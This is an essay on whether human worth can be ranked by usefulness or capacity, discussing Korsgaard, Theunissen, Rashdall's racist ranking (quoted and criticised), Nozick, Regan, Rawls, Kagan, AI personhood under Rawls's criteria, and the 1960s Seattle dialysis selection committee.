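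A few philosophers deny that the regress has to stop. John Dewey thought it was a mistake to draw up a timeless list of ends, because what is an end in one situation is a means in another. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value is extrinsic. He thought we could never know that something had value for its own sake, so the idea could play no part in our reasoning. Dewey's observation is compatible with the regress argument, since a good dinner can be a means to staying alive and also be worth having for itself. Beardsley's argument is about what we can know, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that our not knowing whether anything has intrinsic value wouldn't show that nothing does. Even if he were right, someone who wants to rank people by usefulness would still be left with the circle of the doctor and the cook, and no way of giving either of them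 a value.

### Goals and persons

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing could stop the regress. Moore holds that what is good in itself is what ought to exist for its own sake, so intrinsic value concerns how the world should be. Darwall objects that valuing a person is different. Suppose a friend has a terminal illness and faces misery and a terrible change of personality. We can care about her for her own sake without thinking that she ought to go on existing, because we want her to exist only if that is good for her. Moore could answer that what we value is the state of affairs in which she flourishes. Darwall agrees that we value this state of affairs too, but thinks we do so because we value her.

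In her doctoral dissertation, *The Value of Humanity*, L. Nandi Theunissen noticed a similar difficulty in Kant's claim that people are ends. An end is normally something to bring about, and it is unclear what it would mean to bring about a person who already exists. Kant's answer was that people are a special kind of end, one that limits what we may do. We can also say that we did something "for her sake", where the person isn't a result we are trying to produce.

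This matters to the usefulness-only reading because a goal, in the ordinary sense, is always a result. If only results matter for their own sake, a person can count only as a cause of good results or as the place where they occur. Critics of utilitarianism object that this treats people as mere receptacles for happiness. But a defender of goals can reply that this is a perfectly good way to treat people if it makes their lives go well, and the regress argument does not refute that reply.

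### Could usefulness make people matter for their own sake?

So far the argument has assumed that value based on usefulness is always borrowed from something else. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, gives a reason to doubt this. She separates the question of where a thing's value comes from, which may be its own nature or its relations to other things, from the question of whether we value it as an end or as a means. She uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for the source of the value, and "final" and "instrumental" for the way we value the thing. (Final value, in her terms, is value for its own sake, which most philosophers simply call intrinsic value.)

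One of her examples is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. The pan's value comes from its role in people's lives, and so from its relations to other things, but its owner may still prize it for its own sake. People who confuse the two distinctions tend to overlook this possibility. They conclude, for instance, that if a piece of music is good only because listeners enjoy it, it must be a mere means to enjoyment.

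Korsgaard thinks that neither Moore nor Kant confused the distinctions, but that they disagreed about whether our interest in something can make it good as an end. Moore thought that what is good as an end is good whether or not anyone takes an interest in it. Korsgaard defends Kant's view that rational choice can make a thing good.

She also says that we value some luxurious instruments for their own sakes "under the condition of their usefulness". This suggests a more sophisticated version of the usefulness-only reading, in which people do matter for their own sake, but because of how useful they are. The doctor's value would then depend on her usefulness without being derived from the cook's value, so the equations for the island would no longer apply.

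This version escapes the regress, but it has an odd consequence. If someone's value doesn't come from the purpose he serves, it shouldn't depend on whether that purpose is good. An assistant who was very useful to a gang of kidnappers would matter for his own sake, and would matter more than a clumsy assistant. We could avoid this by counting only usefulness for good purposes, but then we need to know which purposes are good, and we again have to justify a goal.

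The comparison with the frying pan doesn't help much either. The pan's role in people's lives seems to give it value because we already assume that those people, or their lives, matter. If people matter because of their own role in something, we need to know what else matters and gives that role its value. W. D. Ross would have denied that the pan is good for its own sake, and said that the good thing is the fact that it plays this role. If we said the same about a nurse, her value would lie in the fact that somebody does her job, and she could lose that value to an equally good replacement.

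Korsgaard's defence of rational choice is also the basis of a different argument, that our goals get their value from persons. In *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, Ridge (2005) sets out its steps. When we consider a choice of ours rational, we must think that what we chose is good, in the sense of being worth choosing. Something has to explain why it is good, and defenders of the argument say the best explanation is that a rational agent chose it, because any alternative seems to require an untenable form of moral realism (roughly, the view that things are good or bad independently of our attitudes). They conclude that rational agents are the source of the value of everything they choose, and that we must value them accordingly.

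If this argument worked, it would rule out treating people as mere means to the goals they choose. But a realist about value will say we choose relief from pain because it is good, not the other way round. The last step is also doubtful, because something can give value to other things without having that value itself, just as a committee can award medals without having won any.

### Theunissen's account: being good for ourselves

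David Velleman and Joseph Raz start from benefit instead of choice to argue that persons have value. They claim that what is good for us matters only because we matter. Their first premise is that helping to bring about something bad isn't valuable. Spreading lies about an election might advance the cause of white nationalism, but that gives nobody a reason to do it, because the cause is pernicious. They think the same goes for things that are good for people in their own right, such as art and friendship. If people didn't matter, it wouldn't matter that art enriches them. And people must matter in a way that doesn't depend on being good for anything else, or the regress would start again.

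Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, agrees that people matter but rejects this argument. She accepts that a thing's instrumental value depends on the value of what it leads to. But when a novel enriches someone, she argues, the value lies in the enrichment, a good relation between the novel and its reader, and we can explain that value fully without first establishing that the reader is valuable. In earlier work she had conceded that what is good for people matters only if people are valuable, but she dropped this claim after the philosopher Kenny Walden told her that it conceded too much.

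Her own account begins from the hypothesis that to be good is to be good for, or beneficial to, someone or something. She treats the value of human beings as a hard test for this hypothesis. Being "good for" someone includes more than being useful to them. Going to the theatre might be good for me because it gives me something to say at dinner, but also because it is absorbing and enlarges my imagination.

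If whatever is valuable can be good for someone, anyone explaining why human beings are valuable has to say whom we can be good for. Theunissen proposes that we are valuable because we can be good for ourselves. She thinks there is a lot to be said for the more obvious answer, that we are good for one another, because human beings depend on each other so deeply. But she rejects it as the basis of our value because it would make each person's worth depend on their role in someone else's life.

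Theunissen argues that people are valuable because they can value things, which means having final ends, the aims that give shape to a life. Someone who has made philosophy a final end, for example, will get up on a Sunday morning to go to a conference. People live well by pursuing worthwhile ends in the right way, and living well is good for the person who does it. The capacity to value is therefore valuable because using it makes up a good life.

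Theunissen's explanation avoids the circularity in the example of the doctor and the cook. If a person's value were simply the value she has for herself, the equation would be *d* = *d*, which any number satisfies. Theunissen instead starts with the good of living well, whose value doesn't depend on the person's value, and uses it to explain why the person has value. Her change of mind about Velleman and Raz matters here because the explanation would be circular if living well mattered only because the person mattered, and the person mattered only because she could live well.

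The account keeps the close connection between value and benefit that probably attracts many people to the usefulness-only reading, but it changes who has to benefit. The researcher's cure doesn't affect her worth as a person, and C's dependence on others doesn't affect his, because both can have ends and live by them.

Theunissen considers the objection that this is a sophisticated form of egoism. If I am valuable because I am good for myself, why should anyone else care? She replies with an idea from Thomas Nagel, who thought that some things that are good for a person, such as food and shelter, give everyone a reason to want that person to have them. Nagel thought this didn't extend to personal projects like climbing Mount Kilimanjaro. Theunissen thinks it does, because the climb involves skill, trust and knowledge of an unfamiliar place, which anyone can recognise as part of a good human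 life. She concludes that we all have reason to protect other people's capacity to value and to support them in using it, although nobody can support everyone and each of us has to choose how to help.

Theunissen's account also depends on cruelty not being good for the cruel. Otherwise part of our value would lie in our ability to enjoy oppressing people. She gives the example of a relative who gets in touch only when he needs something. We wish he would take a real interest in us, partly for his own sake, because he is missing the pleasure of friendship. This is persuasive about the relative, but it doesn't cover somebody who loves his friends and cheats strangers. Theunissen says she has only outlined an answer.

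*The Value of Humanity by Nandi Theunissen (Oxford University Press, 2020)* (2021), a review of Theunissen's earlier book, makes a smaller complaint in a note, that it seems to strain the ordinary meaning of "good for" to say that a capacity is good for its own exercise. The complaint is right, but it concerns only the phrase, and we could state most of the account without it by saying that people matter because they can live good lives of their own.

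### Whether the account still ranks people

Theunissen wants to explain a value that all human beings share, and she argues that some differences that might seem to affect it do not. Bad luck can make a life go worse without reducing the person's worth, because that worth depends on what people contribute to their own flourishing by valuing things. People who value the wrong things don't lose their worth either, since they still have the capacity to value better ones.

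But the capacity itself seems to come in degrees. Some people form rich, long-term plans and revise them intelligently, while someone with advanced dementia may have few lasting aims or none. If the capacity is valuable because of the good life it makes possible, then presumably a greater capacity is more valuable. Theunissen could adopt a threshold view, on which having any final ends at all is enough for full worth. That view is consistent with her account of why valuing matters but doesn't follow from it, so she would need a separate argument for why differences above the threshold don't affect a person's worth.

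Theunissen also resists the ranking by denying that we must compare amounts of well-being before deciding whom to help. Thomas Hurka argues that if we can promote either A's well-being or B's, we can tell which act is right only by asking which outcome is better, not merely better for A or for B. Theunissen replies that this assumes consequentialism. I can put my sister first without believing that her flourishing objectively matters more than a stranger's. Theunissen takes the same attitude to other species, and doesn't find it obvious that human well-being matters more than that of other animals. Her reply works well when one of the people in danger is the rescuer's sister, but it gives no guidance to a rescuer choosing between two strangers.

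Even if the account does yield degrees, they would be degrees of the capacity to live well, not of the capacity to do good for others. A hermit absorbed in music and astronomy could rank above a joyless researcher who saves thousands of people. The two capacities would partly overlap, because Theunissen thinks that friendship, justice and concern for others are part of living well, much as Godwin put the man of benevolence at the top of his ranking of lives. But a devoted doctor who, through bad luck, cured none of her patients would rank as high as one who cured them all.

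## Rights, equal standing and the sacrifice objection, 1907 to 2026

Ranking people by their capacity to live well can be used to justify serious harm. Hastings Rashdall, an Anglican clergyman who taught philosophy at New College, Oxford, used such a ranking in *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907) to argue that some peoples might have to be sacrificed for others.

### Rashdall and the "higher life"

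Rashdall was an ideal utilitarian. He thought that the right act is whichever produces the most good, and that virtue, knowledge and pleasure are all good in themselves. According to a review of Jeremy Waldron's *One Another's Equals* in Standpoint (2017), he held that if not everyone can have the best kind of life, society should benefit the minority "capable of highest intellectual cultivation", whom he equated with "the higher races". He concluded that countless Chinese and black people might have to lose their well-being, and perhaps in the end their existence, so that "a higher life may be possible for a much smaller number of white men".

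He had in mind excluding the "lower races" from economic competition with the "higher" ones, not massacring them. But he foresaw that they might die as a result, and he accepted that.

This is racism, and the factual claim behind it is false, because no race has a greater capacity for virtue, knowledge or happiness than any other. Correcting the claim isn't enough to answer Rashdall, though. His principle was that a higher life is more valuable in itself than a lower one, even if fewer people can have it and the rest gain nothing from it. Somebody with no racial prejudice could apply that principle to individuals, perhaps by giving everyone an examination. This is partly why Waldron thinks the passage is worth studying. The abstract of *Lecture one* (University of Edinburgh, 2024) describes the theory as "a form of philosophical racism" and says it is worth examining because it shows clearly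 what a believer in human equality has to deny, and because it hints at how people might revive that view.

Rashdall's argument doesn't require the favoured minority to do anything for anyone else. In the notation used earlier, it depends on *w*, the good in a person's own life, not on *s*. It doesn't need a multiplier *m* either, because Rashdall held that one person's good counts for as much as the like good of anyone else. He could give everyone's interests equal weight and still favour the few because he believed their lives contained better things. Godwin's argument from happiness for saving Fénelon has the same structure.

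The argument is weak even on Rashdall's own assumptions. He ranked virtue above intellectual activity, yet he chose the favoured few for their capacity for intellectual cultivation. A farmer who has never read a book can be as honest and generous as an Oxford don. Rashdall also allowed that enough of a lower good can outweigh a smaller amount of a higher one. The losses of "countless" people would therefore count heavily against the gains of a few, unless the difference in value between their lives were enormous.

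Waldron had used an opponent of this kind in *Basic equality* (2008), where he tries to clarify human equality by asking what a philosophical racist would deny. In the later book he distinguishes two claims. Continuous equality is the claim that no division among human beings resembles the one people commonly draw between humans and other animals. Distinctive equality adds that humans are equals because of something other animals lack. Continuous equality is enough to exclude Rashdall's view, and even someone who thinks animals are our equals too can accept continuous equality.

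### The sacrifice objection in four steps

A ranking of lives doesn't imply by itself that anyone may be killed. According to the sacrifice objection, the scaling view would permit us to abandon or kill less capable beings for the sake of more capable ones. Written out for the case of killing, the argument has four steps:

1. A has more value than B.
2. We ought always to preserve as much value as we can.
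3. No right of B's stands in the way.
4. So if killing B is the only way to save A, we may kill B.

The scaling view provides only step 1. A consequentialist adds step 2, and step 3 then follows, because if we ought always to preserve the most value, B can't have a right that forbids doing so. The conclusion also becomes stronger, since we would be obliged, not merely permitted, to kill B.

Steps 2 and 3 are still worth listing separately, because a person can reject step 2 without giving B any protection. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler defended the view that people are always permitted to produce the best outcome but not always required to, since they may give extra weight to their own lives and projects. On that view, B may refuse to give up his heart, and a surgeon may take it. Godwin's valet was in roughly the opposite position, because he had a duty to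 die for Fénelon but nobody was clearly entitled to make him.

Rejecting step 1 isn't enough to protect B, because two lives would still outweigh his even if all lives had equal value. Step 3 therefore matters most for B. If he has a strong enough right not to be killed, it doesn't matter how A ranks or how many people like A need B's organs.

Someone who ranks A above B can still say that B has such a right. The ranking would then apply only where nobody's rights are at stake, as when a rescuer chooses between two drowning people or a charity decides which famine to relieve.

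This combination prevents the killing but does much less to prevent abandonment. Suppose a government believed Rashdall's ranking and respected everyone's right not to be killed or robbed. It could still send all its grain to the people it ranked highest and let millions of others starve, unless those people also had a right to aid. So a defender of the scaling view who relies on rights has to say which rights people have, because a right not to be killed is not enough to exclude the worst things a ranking might lead to.

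### Nozick's constraints and the beings above us

Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of such rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). To argue against utilitarianism, he imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than the victims lose. Suppose a hundred people each have 40 units of good ahead of them, and the monster would gain 50 units by eating any one of them. If it eats them all, it gains 5,000 units and they lose 4,000. Utilitarians seem to have to approve, because the total rises by 1,000.

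The monster wins because its *w* is so large. Neither *s* nor *m* explains the result, since the monster doesn't help anybody and its interests get no extra weight. It is Rashdall's minority reduced to a single member, except that Nozick stipulates that its greater capacity for a good life is real. We therefore can't answer him by correcting the facts, as we can with Rashdall.

Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we can't really imagine a being whose life is worth millions of times as much as ours, so we shouldn't trust our reaction to it. This reply is reasonable for the most extreme monsters but less convincing for the one above, which gains only a quarter more from each death than the victim loses.

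Nozick's own answer was that rights are side constraints, which limit how anyone may promote their goals. If the goal were to minimize violations of rights, the police could frame an innocent man to stop a riot in which a mob would kill five people. On Nozick's view they may not frame him, even though more violations will then occur.

Nozick defended a constraint against violating one person's rights even to prevent more violations. He was answering the objection that it is irrational to consider violations so bad and not want fewer of them. He replied that there is no social entity that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good, only different individual people with their own lives. If we use one of them to benefit others, he gets no compensating good, and the life he loses is the only one he has. Nozick left open whether a constraint could give way to prevent a catastrophe.

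The constraint applies most clearly to using people, as when a surgeon takes B's heart. It would equally forbid killing A for B's sake, and it makes no exception for a victim who does little good. Frances Kamm has suggested that a doctor who passes over a less useful patient also treats him merely as a means, but that is a question about rescue.

Nozick then considered a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this position we may sacrifice animals whenever the total benefit is large enough, but we may not sacrifice people. He was not satisfied with it, partly because it made him wonder where we would stand if there were beings above us. He described three possible kinds of status:

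- Nobody may sacrifice a being with the first status for the sake of any other being.
- A being with the second status may be sacrificed for beings at a higher level, but not for beings at its own level.
- A being with the third status may be sacrificed for beings at its own level or above.

We usually put ourselves in the first group, whose members may not be sacrificed for anything, and animals in the third. Nozick pointed out that we might belong in the second, whose members may be sacrificed for superior beings but not for one another. We have only known the ban on using people in a world where the beneficiaries would be other people, and there the first and second kinds of status forbid the same things. So our confidence that nobody may sacrifice us for other humans isn't evidence that nobody may sacrifice us for anything. Later philosophers have discussed such superior beings under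 the name "post-persons".

Nozick's best suggestion was that people have rights because they can shape their lives according to some overall conception of how they want to live. We would still have this ability if more impressive beings arrived, which is a reason to think we would keep our rights. But this doesn't show that the constraint protects us from everyone, since a believer in the second status could say that the ability gives us protection only from our equals. Nozick's suggestion also leaves out infants, who can't yet plan a life, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities, who will never be able to, so their rights would have to come from something else.

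### Regan's receptacles and Chappell's reply

Tom Regan wanted to protect those individuals, along with many animals. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he charged utilitarians with treating individuals as mere receptacles of value. He said that in their view we are like cups that hold sweet or bitter liquid. Only the liquid has value, so there would be no objection to smashing one cup if that left more sweet liquid in the others.

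Regan thought that individuals have inherent value, which doesn't depend on how pleasant their lives are or how useful they are to anyone. He attributed it to every "subject-of-a-life", a being with beliefs, desires, memory, emotions, some sense of its own future and a welfare that matters to it. Normal mammals of a year or more meet this condition. So do many people with severe cognitive disabilities, even if they can't make moral decisions. Regan treated the condition as sufficient for inherent value but didn't claim it was necessary, and he thought we should give infants the benefit of the doubt.

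Regan also held that all subjects-of-a-life have this value equally. He rejected perfectionism, here meaning the view that what people are due depends on how far they have certain excellences, such as intellectual or artistic talent. On that view, less gifted people could owe their labour, and even their freedom, to more gifted ones. Regan considered this pernicious because it could justify slavery and caste, and he pointed out that nobody deserves credit for being born with talent.

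These are good reasons to hope that perfectionism is false, but they don't show that inherent value is equal. People can believe that slavery is abhorrent because slaves have rights, without claiming that everybody is equal in value. Regan's criterion also includes several features that come in degrees. Some subjects-of-a-life remember far more than others and look much further ahead, and he needed a reason why those differences don't matter once a being qualifies.

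For Regan, equal inherent value didn't require treating every life alike in an emergency. In one of his cases, a lifeboat can hold only four, but there are five survivors: four normal adult humans and a dog. Regan thought the dog should go overboard, because death would take much more from any of the humans. He added that the answer would be the same with a million dogs, since no single dog would lose as much as any one of the humans. So he rejected step 1 as a claim about status, but still ranked the individuals in the boat by what each would lose. He also rejected step 2, because he refused to add up the dogs' losses.

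Regan's charge is a serious objection to the scaling view. It applies even more strongly to the usefulness-only reading than to utilitarianism, because a utilitarian at least counts the happiness in B's own life.

Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, argues that the charge applies only to crude forms of utilitarianism, and he separates several complaints that it combines. One is that utilitarians care about happiness instead of the people who have it. Someone might relieve Bob's agony simply because she wants there to be less agony in the universe, helping Bob only as a side effect. Chappell agrees that her attitude is perverse, but utilitarians can say that suffering is bad because it is bad for the person who suffers. To show the difference, he imagines that she comes to believe that some pain is good for Bob in itself. Concern for Bob would then no longer give her a reason to remove that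 pain, but a concern only for the amount of pain still would.

The complaint Chappell takes most seriously is that utilitarians treat people as fungible, or interchangeable, like banknotes. In his example, Connie has enough antidote for only one of two poisoning victims. She sees that total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, and she feels as indifferent as she would between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell thinks she is making a deep moral mistake. We are indifferent between banknotes because we want each only as a means to something else, so Connie's indifference suggests that she sees the victims as means to a larger total.

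Chappell's solution is to change what Connie values without changing what she does. On token-monistic utilitarianism, only the total of everyone's welfare is good in itself. On token-pluralistic utilitarianism, which he defends, each person's welfare is a separate final good. A pluralist Connie would want each victim to live for that victim's own sake. She would be torn, because her reasons to save each were equally strong, and whomever she saved, she would have something to regret about the other, whereas nobody regrets spending five dollars to get ten.

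This seems right as an account of how a utilitarian can value people. Chappell also shows that weighing one person's good against another's isn't the same as treating either as a mere means, since a parent with one dose of medicine and two sick children has to weigh their interests too. But this account gives B no extra protection. If the surgeon can save two people by killing him, with no other harmful effects, a pluralist utilitarian adds up the same numbers as a monist one and also concludes that the surgeon should kill him, though she will regret B's death for his sake. Chappell doesn't claim otherwise. He says that critics may still think utilitarians are wrong about which acts are right, and that this is a different objection.

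His account is also compatible with unequal weights. Someone could value A's welfare and B's welfare as two distinct goods and give A's twice the weight. So anyone who wants to deny step 1 also needs an argument for valuing people equally.

### Rawls's minimum and Arneson's question

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that people are entitled to equal justice because of two capacities, which he later called the two moral powers. One is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes life worth living. The other is the capacity for a sense of justice, that is, to understand fair terms of cooperation and want to act on them.

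People differ in both capacities. Rawls's answer was that equality depends on a range property, which something has fully as long as it falls within certain limits. For example, all the points inside a circle are equally inside it, whether they are near the centre or almost touching the edge. In the same way, everyone who has the two capacities to some minimum degree has the same standing, however far they exceed that minimum. Rawls described an exceptional capacity for a sense of justice as a natural asset like any other talent. It might suit someone to be a judge, but it doesn't entitle her to stronger basic rights than the people who appear before her.

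This is the threshold view. Rawls said that a being with the capacity receives full protection even if the capacity has not yet developed, so the view covers a baby who will one day have a sense of justice. He admitted that people who permanently lack the capacity might present a difficulty, and he set it aside. In this book he claimed only that the capacity is sufficient for equal justice and left open whether it is necessary. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities might therefore have equal standing on other grounds, which he didn't specify.

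Richard Arneson asked the obvious question in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (1999). If a capacity is important enough to give its owner moral status, why doesn't having more of it give a higher status? Suppose we could score the capacity from 0 to 100 and the minimum were 10. Two people who scored 11 and 90 would be equals, although they are 79 points apart. Two beings who scored 9 and 11 would have different standing, although they are only two points apart. (The scores are illustrative.)

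The circle shows that everyone above a minimum has some properties equally, which nobody doubted. It doesn't explain why standing should depend on being inside the circle instead of on the distance from the centre. A believer in the scaling view could accept that A and B are both inside, and reply that the distance is what matters.

In a later essay, Arneson argued that basic equality is neither acceptable nor rejectable, because we can't find a good argument for it and can't bring ourselves to give it up. "In this area of thought, the available positions are all bad," he wrote. If standing rose with rational capacity, infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities would rank lowest, which is one reason hardly anyone wants to accept that view.

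Waldron responds by combining several capacities, including reason, personal autonomy, moral thought and the capacity to love. Each has its own range, and together they make up a human life. Standpoint objects that this doesn't help a person who has none of them, since combining absent capacities adds nothing. Waldron replies that such a person had the potential for these capacities, which was damaged or frustrated. That is plausible for someone who suffered a brain injury at birth, but much less so for someone whose genes never allowed the capacities to develop, unless the relevant potential belongs to the species instead of the individual. In that case, the person's standing no longer rests on their own capacities.

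### Carter on not looking inside

Ian Carter tried to answer Arneson in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011). He argued that we need an independent moral reason for considering only whether people fall within the range and ignoring differences within it, and that respect provides one. In his view, to respect people as agents, we may check that they have the minimum ability to run their own lives, but we must not then grade how well they can do it, an attitude he called opacity respect.

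For example, an official registering voters can ask how old someone is. If she also assessed how well each applicant reasoned and gave the cleverest two votes, many applicants would feel humiliated, including some who had done well. On Carter's account, she would be wrong to inspect them in this way even if her assessments were accurate. His answer improves on the circle because it explains why we should ignore real differences.

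Opacity respect isn't appropriate in every relationship. Teachers have to assess their pupils, and doctors their patients. Carter was mainly concerned with the relation between citizens and their political institutions, so his argument gives a state a reason not to rank its citizens by ability. It doesn't show that they would be equal if everything about them were taken into account. An opponent can also ask why respect takes this form, and may suspect that it appeals only to people who already believe in equality.

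Carter's argument gives much less reason to reject the priority reading of the scaling view than the status reading. A rescuer can't apply the status reading without judging how capable each person is, so if opacity respect is required, she isn't permitted to use it. She can often apply the priority reading without assessing anyone's abilities. If the newspapers have reported that A is about to finish a vaccine, the rescuer knows that other people depend on A's survival, and she doesn't have to form any opinion about A's intelligence.

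People below the minimum aren't entitled to opacity respect, and giving it to them could be cruel. A carer has to look closely at what a toddler or a person with advanced dementia can understand, and sometimes has to overrule them. Carter's argument doesn't imply that their suffering matters less, but their claims have to rest on something else, such as their interests. He leaves it to others to explain why those claims should be as strong as everyone else's.

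### Kagan's defence of degrees

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees, a view most of these philosophers are trying to avoid. He thinks it depends on psychological capacities, such as the ability to plan, to reflect on oneself and to have complex preferences. People have more of these capacities than dogs, and dogs have more than mice. If a person and a mouse would benefit equally from something, Kagan thinks the person's benefit counts for more. This extra weight is the multiplier *m*. Kagan is therefore the clearest defender of something like the status reading, although his *m* rises with an individual's mental capacities and not with how much good the individual does.

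One of Kagan's arguments starts from a widely held principle, that we should give some priority to whoever is worse off. A mouse's life contains much less good than almost any human's, so if mice had the same status as people, we might have to transfer enormous resources to them. Kagan finds this hard to believe and thinks the best explanation is that mice have weaker claims. A critic could reply that we should reconsider the principle, or that we could do very little to give a mouse a richer life.

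Kagan holds that animals can have rights against harm, but weaker ones than ours, so a smaller benefit to others is enough to override them. A victim's status would then affect both how much its loss counts and how large a benefit could justify that loss.

If we may kill a being of full status only when the gain is ten times the loss, then killing one with 40 units of good ahead of it and no effect on anyone else requires a gain of 400. If the being has half the status, its loss counts as 20, so a gain of 200 is enough. If its right not to be killed is also half as strong, the gain has to be only five times the loss, so 100 is enough, which is what saving the researcher was worth on the priority reading. (These figures are illustrative, not Kagan's.) So saying that everyone has rights doesn't safely answer the sacrifice objection unless the rights are equally strong.

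Kagan recognises that his view might give some people a higher status than others, since people differ in the relevant capacities. For practical purposes he recommends a few broad levels, with all ordinary people on the same one, because we can't measure the capacities accurately and ordinary people have to be able to follow the rules. The advice is sensible, but it makes human equality a useful simplification, and much of the case for it would disappear if somebody invented a reliable test. A being whose capacities exceeded ours by as much as ours exceed a dog's would presumably belong on a higher level.

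Kagan's view is also uncomfortable for anyone who thks that all human beings are equal regardless of their abilities. Infants' current mental capacities are no greater than those of many animals, but Kagan allows that their potential can raise their status. For people with severe cognitive disabilities, he has appealed to the fact that they could have been persons, even though they are not and never will be. That might give them a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, but not obviously as high a status as everyone else's. This argument also faces much the same difficulty as Waldron's appeal to damaged potential, because it is unclear why a life that someone could have had should affect how much their pain counts now.

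### Artificial persons

If equal standing depends on two capacities, something other than a human being could in principle have them. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) apply Rawls's criteria to AI systems. They use his later book *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he says that having the two moral powers to the minimum degree is necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice.

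Most philosophers who discuss the moral status of AI ask whether a system could be sentient, meaning that things could feel good or bad to it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither of Rawls's moral powers requires sentience. Rawls wanted his conception of a person to avoid disputed theories about the mind, so that citizens who disagree about them could all accept it. If a system could reliably form and revise its own aims, and understand and act on fair terms of cooperation, it would satisfy his conception whether or not it felt anything.

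They don't think today's systems qualify, or that future ones will without deliberate design. A moral power has to be stable and lasting, because Rawls attributes it to a person over a complete life. A copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes might conceivably feel something in that time, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. But they think a system would need only roughly ordinary human competence to qualify. This fits the threshold view, on which superhuman ability wouldn't give a system higher standing than ours.

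Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe four ways to respond to the possibility of such a system:

- **Revise:** add sentience to Rawls's criteria, so that a system that feels nothing can't qualify.
- **Reject:** conclude that the criteria are wrong and adopt a different account of persons.
- **Extend:** give artificial persons the same rights and duties as human ones.
- **Rethink:** accept them as persons, but work out afresh what persons so different from each other would owe one another.

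They tentatively prefer the last. They argue that adding sentience would bring back the controversy Rawls was trying to avoid. They also think identical treatment would make little sense, because artificial persons would differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to continue existing, and why they would cooperate. A right to medical care, for instance, would have to mean something different for a being that somebody could pause and restart.

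Many people will find it more natural to reject the criteria. If the two moral powers are necessary for equal membership, a person with a profound cognitive disability who feels pain and loves her family might not count as a full member of society, while a machine that feels nothing would. Rawls's earlier, weaker claim that the powers are sufficient doesn't exclude her, but it still includes the machine. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply to defenders of sentience that even if an AI system could suffer, we might wrong it by treating it merely as something that suffers, just as we would wrong a human being by treating them that way. That is a good reason to think more than sentience matters, but it doesn't show that sentience is unnecessary.

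The dispute would matter to anyone deciding whether to destroy such a system. A utilitarian who thinks that only feelings are good or bad would give a system without feelings a *w* of zero. Its whole value would lie in *s*, so she would apply the usefulness-only formula and switch the system off as soon as a slightly better replacement was available. On Rawls's criteria, the same system would have claims of its own, and its owner couldn't override them by showing that the replacement would do more good.

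## Choosing which patient to save by usefulness, from the 1960s to today

A doctor who has more dying patients than machines can't use a right not to be killed to choose between them, because some will die whatever she does. Doctors in Seattle faced that choice repeatedly in the early 1960s, and they left it to seven members of the public. Philosophers, lawyers and doctors have argued ever since about whether a patient's usefulness to other people should affect his chance of treatment.

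### The Seattle committee

People whose kidneys fail permanently die within weeks unless something else cleans their blood. An artificial kidney machine had existed since the Second World War, but each connection destroyed an artery and a vein, so a patient could have only a few sessions. In March 1960 Belding Scribner's team at the University of Washington put a U-shaped Teflon tube into the forearm of Clyde Shields, a dying machinist, and left it there so they could connect him to the machine repeatedly. He lived another eleven years. The centre that opened in Seattle in January 1962 had three machines and room for about nine patients, according to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought*.

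Doctors first screened out applicants with other serious illnesses, and they advised the committee to reject children and people over 45. The committee then chose among the rest. The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) listed its members in *Life* magazine as a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They were anonymous and unpaid, and they knew the patients only by number. "We really dumped it on them," one of the doctors admitted. The doctors gave the committee no guidance on how to choose.

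At their first meeting the members discussed drawing straws, and the surgeon nearly voted for it. Instead they listed factors to consider, including age, sex, marriage, dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential. They also decided to consider only residents of Washington State, because state taxes had helped pay for the research. This rule eliminated their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state.

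Alexander pieced together one meeting from the members' memories. Five candidates were being considered for two places. The housewife on the committee said that if they wanted the men with the most potential to serve society, they should consider the chemist and the accountant, who had the best education. The banker replied that both men had provided for their families, so their deaths wouldn't burden anybody. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church, which he took as a sign of moral strength. The lawyer said that moral strength would also help the man endure a lingering death. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. It turned down the chemist, the accountant and a woman whose husband couldn't afford to move the family to Seattle.

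Ross (2012), in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America*, describes the committee's main criterion as "social worth", meaning the patient's expected contribution to society. That is roughly right, but the members also asked who would suffer if the patient died, and the two questions favoured different people. In the notation used earlier, both questions are about *s*, the patient's net effect on everybody else, which includes both a father's support for six children and a chemist's discoveries. The banker's odd-sounding argument against the chemist is also about *s*, because a family with savings loses less money when its father dies.

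The committee had much better evidence about some parts of *s* than about others, since it could count an applicant's children but couldn't tell from a sheet of paper what the chemist would discover. Alexander concluded that a sensible applicant would father many children, throw away all his money and fall ill when few others had the same disease. The lawyer thought that, in theory, contribution to society should decide, but he wasn't sure he would value a great painting or a symphony above the needs of a woman with six children.

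### How the selection ended

Alexander's article appeared in November 1962 with a photograph of the seven committee members in shadow. In 1965 NBC broadcast a documentary, *Who Shall Live?*, which focused more on money. Patients had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. The small town of Shelton raised the whole sum for a young milkman through pancake breakfasts, bake sales and daily radio appeals, and the committee accepted him. A war veteran who didn't want his neighbours' charity withdrew his application. Being well liked therefore helped a patient before the committee looked at his file.

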